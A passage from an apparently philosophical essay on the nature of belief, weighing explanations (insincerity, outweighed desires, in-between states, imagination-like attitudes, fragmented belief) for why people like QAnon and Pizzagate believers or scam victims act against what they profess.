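Words are good evidence of belief when few people would say them without believing them, and this goes a long way towards reconciling the two sets of findings. Henrich's learners have reason to doubt the speaker, who might gain by misleading them. A man who says that his wife is an impostor gains nothing by it, so few people would say it without believing it, and his words are good evidence of what he believes. In Ruth's branch, six in ten non-believers say p, so her words are poor evidence and the members should look at what she does. Observers who trusted the deluded man's words and doubted Ruth's would be applying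 the same rule to both.

Being certain that someone holds a belief is different from being inclined to share it. For example, an observer can be certain that a man believes his wife is an impostor without being at all inclined to believe that she is one.

A strict order would still conflict with Bayes' rule, under which conduct should always count for something, even when a speaker seems sincere. The experiments show that one kind of mismatch did not overturn an attribution, but they don't show that observers ignore conduct altogether. If the members do come close to ignoring conduct, though, Ruth has to convince them only once that she is sincere, and they will then overlook the postal ballot.

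### Sally, George and the pizzeria

Westra compares Sally, who looks for her marble in the wrong place, with George, a man whom a comedian interviewed for *The Daily Show* in 2021. George supported QAnon, a false conspiracy theory about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of satanic child abusers. He was certain that Trump was still president and was running the armed forces. The comedian asked whether that meant Trump was to blame for what had happened in Afghanistan, and George said no.

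Sally will change her mind as soon as she sees the marble in the box. Westra suspects that George would keep his belief even if someone took him to inspect the presidential plane, perhaps by deciding that the plane was a fake. George also won't draw an obvious conclusion from what he says he believes.

The false Pizzagate theory held that senior Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a specific restaurant in Washington. Millions of Americans said they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Others left bad reviews on the restaurant's Google page.

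We can infer little from one person's failure to act, as with Ruth's savings, but it is harder to dismiss when a large number of people fail to act. In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, the philosopher Neil Levy calculates that if the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within an easy drive of the restaurant, and thousands of them owned guns. If there were 5,000 such gun owners and only one in a hundred had attempted a rescue, there would have been about 50 attempts. So it is fair to ask what people have in mind when they denounce a child-abuse ring in a restaurant review and do nothing else.

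### Lies, jokes and guesses

Someone whose words and actions disagree may not believe what he says. Soon after Trump's first inauguration, when his staff were claiming a record crowd, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of that inauguration and Barack Obama's, and asked which had more people in it. Obama's crowd was plainly bigger, but 15 per cent of Trump's voters picked the photograph of Trump's. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy (2024) regards this as much better evidence of insincerity than experiments that pay people for accurate answers, because hardly anyone could look at the two pictures and make an honest mistake.

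Some people give false survey answers for fun. In 2020, a government survey suggested that 4 per cent of Americans were gargling with or drinking household cleaners to ward off Covid. A larger survey by Leib Litman and colleagues added questions to catch people who were joking or not paying attention. Almost everyone who reported swallowing cleaner also gave absurd answers, such as that they had died of a heart attack, and nobody credibly reported swallowing it on purpose to ward off the virus. Levy and his colleagues invented a theory that the Canadian army was breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. The 104 participants who endorsed it also endorsed far more existing conspiracy theories than the other participants did.

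People sometimes form an opinion only when asked for one, so their answer is neither a lie nor a report of an existing belief. Someone who has never heard the claim that Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia may ask himself whether it sounds like something she would do, and answer on that basis. He doesn't act on the claim later because he soon forgets the opinion he gave.

Insincerity probably explains many survey answers and some of the restaurant reviews. It fits George less well, since he defended his view at some length to a sceptical interviewer. Levy thinks insincerity can't explain everyone who makes such claims, because they feel too strongly and some have suffered too much for their claims, including those who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

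Passion is weaker evidence than that suggests. *Belief as Attire*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes beliefs that control what a person expects to happen from some professed beliefs that are like a group's uniform, a comparison he borrows from the economist Robin Hanson. People can feel real passion about belonging to a group, and will speak its doctrines passionately whether or not they expect events to bear them out. Ruth could be furious when a newspaper denies p and still not expect anyone to tamper with her ballot.

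### A belief that something else outweighs

A sincere believer may also fail to act because he wants other things more. The reviewer might live a thousand miles away, fear prison or assume that the police would stop him. The psychologist Joseph Sommer defends this kind of explanation. On this account, the reviewer thinks that children are in danger and wants to save them, but his fear for himself is stronger.

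Distance and fear must explain some of the Pizzagate believers' inaction. Levy objects that they can't explain so much of it, since many believers lived near the restaurant and some were police officers. If distance and fear were what held believers back, they would still take easy, safe steps. Someone who thought he had located a child-abuse ring would surely call the authorities, or a journalist if he distrusted them, which takes about as long as writing a review of the restaurant.

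Levy argues that real beliefs can also fail to guide action because people often don't know what follows from them. Many people believe the theory of evolution on their teachers' word, then reason about living things in ways that contradict it. Most Christians could not say how the Trinity should affect their daily lives. Levy compares such beliefs to a treasure map that says only "30 paces from the big palm tree", which is still a map even though it represents the place badly.

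Trust in others can similarly explain George's resistance to evidence. Levy's example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door with nothing behind it and lets her switch. Switching wins two times in three, but when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant said so, more than 10,000 readers wrote to mock her. Readers who couldn't follow the argument would have done better to trust her than their own sense of the odds. If George trusts his sources more than his own eyes, he is trusting the wrong sources, but his reasoning may not be unusual.

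None of this helps explain the pizzeria case because, as Levy accepts, anyone can see what to do about children locked in a basement. It doesn't help much with Ruth either, because the connection between a rigged election and a postal ballot is clear. Perhaps she just finds voting by post convenient and thinks one vote hardly matters.

### Halfway to believing

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would question whether Ruth must either believe p or not. He treats belief as a set of dispositions to act, think and feel, which usually go together but don't always. Ruth says p without hesitation and gets angry when others deny it, but she also posts her ballot calmly and would be astonished if an investigation proved her right. On this account, she is in between believing and not believing p, and once we have listed her dispositions, there is no further fact about whether she believes it.

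Schwitzgebel's account describes many people accurately, and it saves observers from looking for a hidden fact that may not exist. But it fits nearly any pattern of behaviour, so the members can't use it to predict what Ruth will do next. It also doesn't explain why people's dispositions diverge where they do. The pizzeria's critics were willing to talk but not to take risks, and George was inconsistent where consistency would have made him blame his own hero. Schwitzgebel can reply that he is saying what belief is, and that the causes of a mixed pattern are a matter for psychology. Even if he is right, we still need one of the other explanations for those causes.

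### An attitude closer to imagination

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that the word "belief" covers two different attitudes. The first, *factual belief*, guides behaviour wherever it is relevant. A child who pretends that a concrete room is a forest still takes care not to fall, because she still believes that concrete is hard. The second, *religious credence*, is more like the child's pretence. It governs what people say and do in certain settings, such as a church service, and expresses who they are, but it has much less influence elsewhere and doesn't give way to contrary evidence.

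Van Leeuwen, in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, defends this distinction against the philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne, who think that religious people mostly believe their doctrines in the ordinary sense. He objects that their view leaves room only for fakers and fanatics, and that most religious people are neither. A faker might be a minister who has privately become an atheist. A fanatic follows his doctrines in every setting, as the hijackers of September 2001 did.

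He supports this with rough arithmetic. Surveys suggest that about 800 million Muslims, half of them men, say the Qur'an should be read literally. If even 5 per cent of these men factually believed that a suicide attack would earn them paradise, there would be 20 million such men. But in 2014, the worst year on record at the time, there were 545 suicide attacks worldwide. The comparison proves less than he wants, because a person can read scripture literally and conclude that it forbids such attacks. It does count against treating the hijackers as typical.

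Van Leeuwen's better evidence comes from ordinary behaviour. In one study, Christians bid more in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days. In another, people were more willing to pray for a cancer to go into remission than for a severed leg to grow back. Levy answers that these results show only that religious ideas affect conduct when something brings them to mind. The same is true of most complicated ideas, and even scientists fall back on intuition under pressure. He thinks Van Leeuwen models all belief on beliefs like "there is beer in the fridge", and so mistakes a difference in what people believe for a difference in how they believe it.

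Yet Levy allows that some people do mistake imagination for belief, and he calls the result a "shmelief". He thinks it starts as play. People start following QAnon because they enjoy the puzzles, the secret knowledge and the chance to be the hero, and they eventually lose track of the fact that they are playing. For example, "delta omicron", the names of two Covid variants, is an anagram of "media control", and some people treated this as evidence of a plot. Levy finds it hard to see this as a serious attempt to find out the truth.

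Children stop pretending if an adult bites into the play-dough biscuit. Levy's players are harder to bring back to reality because their friends keep the game going and their theory predicts official denials. They can also fall back on related beliefs that are true. When a man asks himself whether he really thinks the vaccine is a weapon, he remembers that drug companies have manipulated trials and make large profits. He does believe those things, and so he returns to the more exciting claim.

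Levy's account fits George and also the reviewer, for whom a bad review is part of the game and a rescue would end it. But Levy has to explain why some players suddenly act as though they were serious, and his account relies on a difference between imagining and believing that players and their friends can't easily detect.

### A belief stored apart from the rest

Eric Mandelbaum and his colleagues, who hold that people automatically believe whatever they take in, explain such conflicts without adding a second attitude besides belief. They argue that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other, and that a situation activates some fragments and not others. On this view, Ruth believes that officials rigged the election, and that belief is active when she is in the branch hall. When she sits at her kitchen table with the ballot in front of her, she uses a different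 fragment, which contains the beliefs that the post arrives and that clerks count the ballots they receive.

This is a natural explanation of the postal ballot. The man who reviews the restaurant is harder to explain this way, because he must be thinking about the children while he types. George contradicts himself on a single subject within a minute of conversation. Mandelbaum can explain George by the "psychological immune system" that protects beliefs central to a person's identity, but then that system, rather than separate storage, explains the contradiction. Levy objects more generally that if minds contain so many conflicting beliefs, it is puzzling that people are as consistent as they are.

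An observer who could follow Ruth home might tell some of these explanations apart. If she really believes p, but in a fragment that isn't active in her kitchen, then reminding her of p as she picks up the envelope should make her hesitate. If the inconvenience of voting in person outweighs her belief, a free lift to the polling station should get her to vote there. If she is pretending, neither will make a difference unless she thinks someone from the branch might hear about it. And if she is caught up in something like a game, a reminder might make her complain loudly about the officials and then post the ballot anyway.

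### Paying without believing

People can also act on a claim they don't believe. *Betting on Scams* (Levy, 2025) describes Eve, who met "Michael" on a dating app when she was lonely, in poor health and out of work. Michael said he was a soldier in South Sudan who had found a box of gold bars, and he asked for £5,000 to ship them to England. She didn't pay that, but she repeatedly sent smaller sums, including £1,200 towards his journey to join her. He then claimed he had been robbed at Tel Aviv airport, and finally supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 for his life. Eve went to the police, who showed her where his photographs came from.

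Some victims of such schemes believe the story, and a crude story may even help the swindler by driving away everyone else at the start. But Levy thinks that many victims have serious doubts and pay anyway, because they are betting on a fantasy. People don't normally stake thousands of pounds at terrible odds, so he contrasts Eve with a lottery player, who can only imagine being rich later. Eve can imagine that a man loves her *now*, and each payment lets her go on enjoying this as something that may be true. Paying also signals to herself that she believes it.

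Levy rejects the simpler explanation that Eve gave Michael's story a low but real probability because, he says, people act on whatever they think most likely when the stakes are high. But people don't always do this. Homeowners pay for fire insurance every year while expecting that the house won't burn down. If Eve thought there was a one in ten chance that Michael was genuine, and a life with him was worth £20,000 to her, the £1,200 was a reasonable gamble by the same rule Ruth uses to decide when to take an umbrella. Levy is right that Eve was not fully convinced, but we may not need a special kind of fantasy to explain what she did.

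He suggests an experiment that could settle the matter. A partner who lies a known proportion of the time tells a player that she has already won and that the money is in a box she can't yet open. If Levy is right, the player will stake more on the partner's claim than on a card draw with the same odds.

On either explanation, a costly act is less conclusive evidence of belief than eating the mushroom in Henrich's example. The finance journalist Charlotte Cowles put 50,000 dollars in a shoebox and gave it to a stranger after nearly five hours on the phone with swindlers. She had told one of them that she didn't believe he worked for the CIA. She was frightened and exhausted, so her case is different from Eve's, but an observer who saw only the handover would have got her beliefs wrong. Similarly, if Ruth puts her savings into the legal challenge, she may still think p is probably false but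 be unable to give up hope that her party won.

### How observers tell kinds of believing apart

Whatever goes on in George's mind, his friends treat his belief differently from how they would treat Sally's. Westra points out that if Sally went straight to the box, we would conclude that she had somehow learned where the marble was. But if George admitted that Trump was no longer president, his friends would accuse him of disloyalty. Westra infers that people have two concepts of belief. They use the *epistemic* concept to keep track of what others take to be true and predict what they will do. They use the *symbolic* concept for beliefs that express a person's identity, and they hold the person to the standards that go with that identity. Any claim can become symbolic. Who won an American election used to be an ordinary matter of fact, but after 2020 it became a test of loyalty among Republicans.

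Language gives some support to this. A lawn sign that begins "In this house, we believe" would sound half-hearted if it said "we think". In an experiment by Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues, people filled in a blank to say that a woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. When she had tried it without success, 62 per cent chose "thinks". When her church taught that prayer heals and medicine doesn't, 74 per cent chose "believes". Van Leeuwen and others found similar contrasts between pairs of words in English, Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama. When they kept the claim the same, the contrast appeared in four of the five languages. Levy suspects that people choose between these words according to the content of the belief, but that doesn't easily explain the aspirin experiment, where the claim was the same in both cases.

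Wesley Buckwalter, David Rose and John Turri make a related distinction between thin belief, which is only taking something to be true, and thick belief, which adds some emotional commitment or a willingness to speak up for it. They described a student whose parents had taught her that the sun goes round the earth, but who could answer questions about the solar system correctly in her physics class. People were more likely to say that she "thinks", on some level, that the earth goes round the sun than that she "believes" it. This might bear on their delusion studies. If "believes" tends to suggest thick belief, and thick belief includes openly avowing something, then people who hear a patient insist that his wife is an impostor have an extra reason to say that he believes it.

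Children start to draw a similar distinction early. Five- to ten-year-olds said that only one side could be right about whether germs are large or small, but that both could be right about which fruit tastes best. Their answers about religious disagreements fell in between, as adults' did.

Vesga and colleagues kept a belief the same and changed only why someone held it. In their first study, 383 people read about a character such as Adam, who hears that his old friend John stole from a charity and doesn't accept it. In one version Adam wants the truth and would change his mind if he saw strong evidence, while in the other he wants to be loyal and would resist it. The odds that participants chose "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high for the loyal character. The odds that they said he had decided *to* believe, rather than decided *whether* to believe, were 2.7 times as high.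 They were also less inclined to describe his belief as a probability. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for how certain he seemed.

A second study, with 723 people, tested the reverse inference. When two people agreed that there was alien life on earth, participants expected the one who said "I think" to care more about evidence than the one who said "I believe".

The third study asked 740 people to predict actions, which is what Ruth's branch needs to do. Some read that one of two speakers had anonymously given 1,000 dollars to research on threats from aliens, which makes sense only if aliens exist. Others read that one had become a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, which shows allegiance whether or not aliens exist. Participants leaned more towards the "I think" speaker for the anonymous gift than for the public role, by a little over half a point on a seven-point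 scale. But they still thought the "I believe" speaker was more likely to have done either, apparently because she sounded more certain. So if Ruth says "I believe p" with feeling, her listeners will expect her to do more of both kinds of action, including things she would rather not do.

Vesga and colleagues admit that their experiments can't exclude a simpler account, in which observers recognise one kind of belief and know that loyalty can distort it. In the first study, they told participants outright that Adam would resist evidence, so the participants' answers may reflect what they had learned about his motives. Even if observers have two concepts, both may refer to the same kind of mental state, and Westra takes no side on whether they do.

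### What an attitude short of belief would cost

The argument that a false belief can have fewer drawbacks than a lie compares believing something with pretending to believe it. Each explanation of Ruth's postal ballot changes that comparison differently.

| If Ruth's professions come from | What she pays for |
|---|---|
| Lying | The effort of the act and the risk of exposure |
| A belief that other desires outweigh | Bad decisions, but only when acting on p is cheap or tempting |
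| An in-between state | Some of the effort of pretending and some bad decisions |
| Something like imagination | Little effort and few bad decisions, but her conduct may give her away |
| A belief stored apart | Bad decisions in situations that bring p to mind |

Two of these possibilities make false belief look less harmful to the believer than it first seemed. If other desires usually outweigh p, or if p affects what Ruth does only in the branch hall, she can believe it sincerely and seldom suffer for it. By contrast, the people who picked the wrong photograph or claimed to drink bleach show that some people readily say what they don't believe, at least when nobody will question them afterwards.

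If Van Leeuwen is right, or Levy is right about play, Ruth has a third option, a state short of full belief that could earn her standing without misleading her about her ballot, her vaccines or her pension. In *Showing our seams* (2018), a reply to Funkhouser, Levy accepts that some beliefs exist mainly as signals but argues that states short of full belief can be signals too, and that these are more plausibly a distinct psychological kind.

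In the invented units used earlier, she loses 417 units by pretending on a hundred occasions and 100 units by holding a false belief that misleads her twice. Suppose that imagining p takes a tenth of a unit of effort each time, because she is absorbed in it and has no story to keep straight. Suppose also that each time there is a one in a thousand chance that someone notices her conduct doesn't fit, with the same penalty of 500 units. Over a hundred occasions she loses about 58 units, which is less than in either of the other cases.

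The result depends on how closely the members watch her. If the chance of exposure is one in a hundred, as it was for the pretender, she loses 327 units by imagining p and would do better to believe it. Members who want displays of the kind Henrich describes would push her towards belief, or at least towards sacrifices. Members who accept a sincere assertion and disregard everything else, as people seem to do with delusions, would reward her for an attitude that hardly affects the rest of her life. Members who share her attitude also voted by post, so they may not think her postal ballot conflicts with what she says.

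An imagined belief can do harm, though. Levy suggests that some of the people who stormed the Capitol may have been betting on a fantasy, much as Eve was. If imagining p led Ruth to make one bad decision, her total loss would rise from 58 units to 108, slightly more than if she had believed p all along and acted on it twice.
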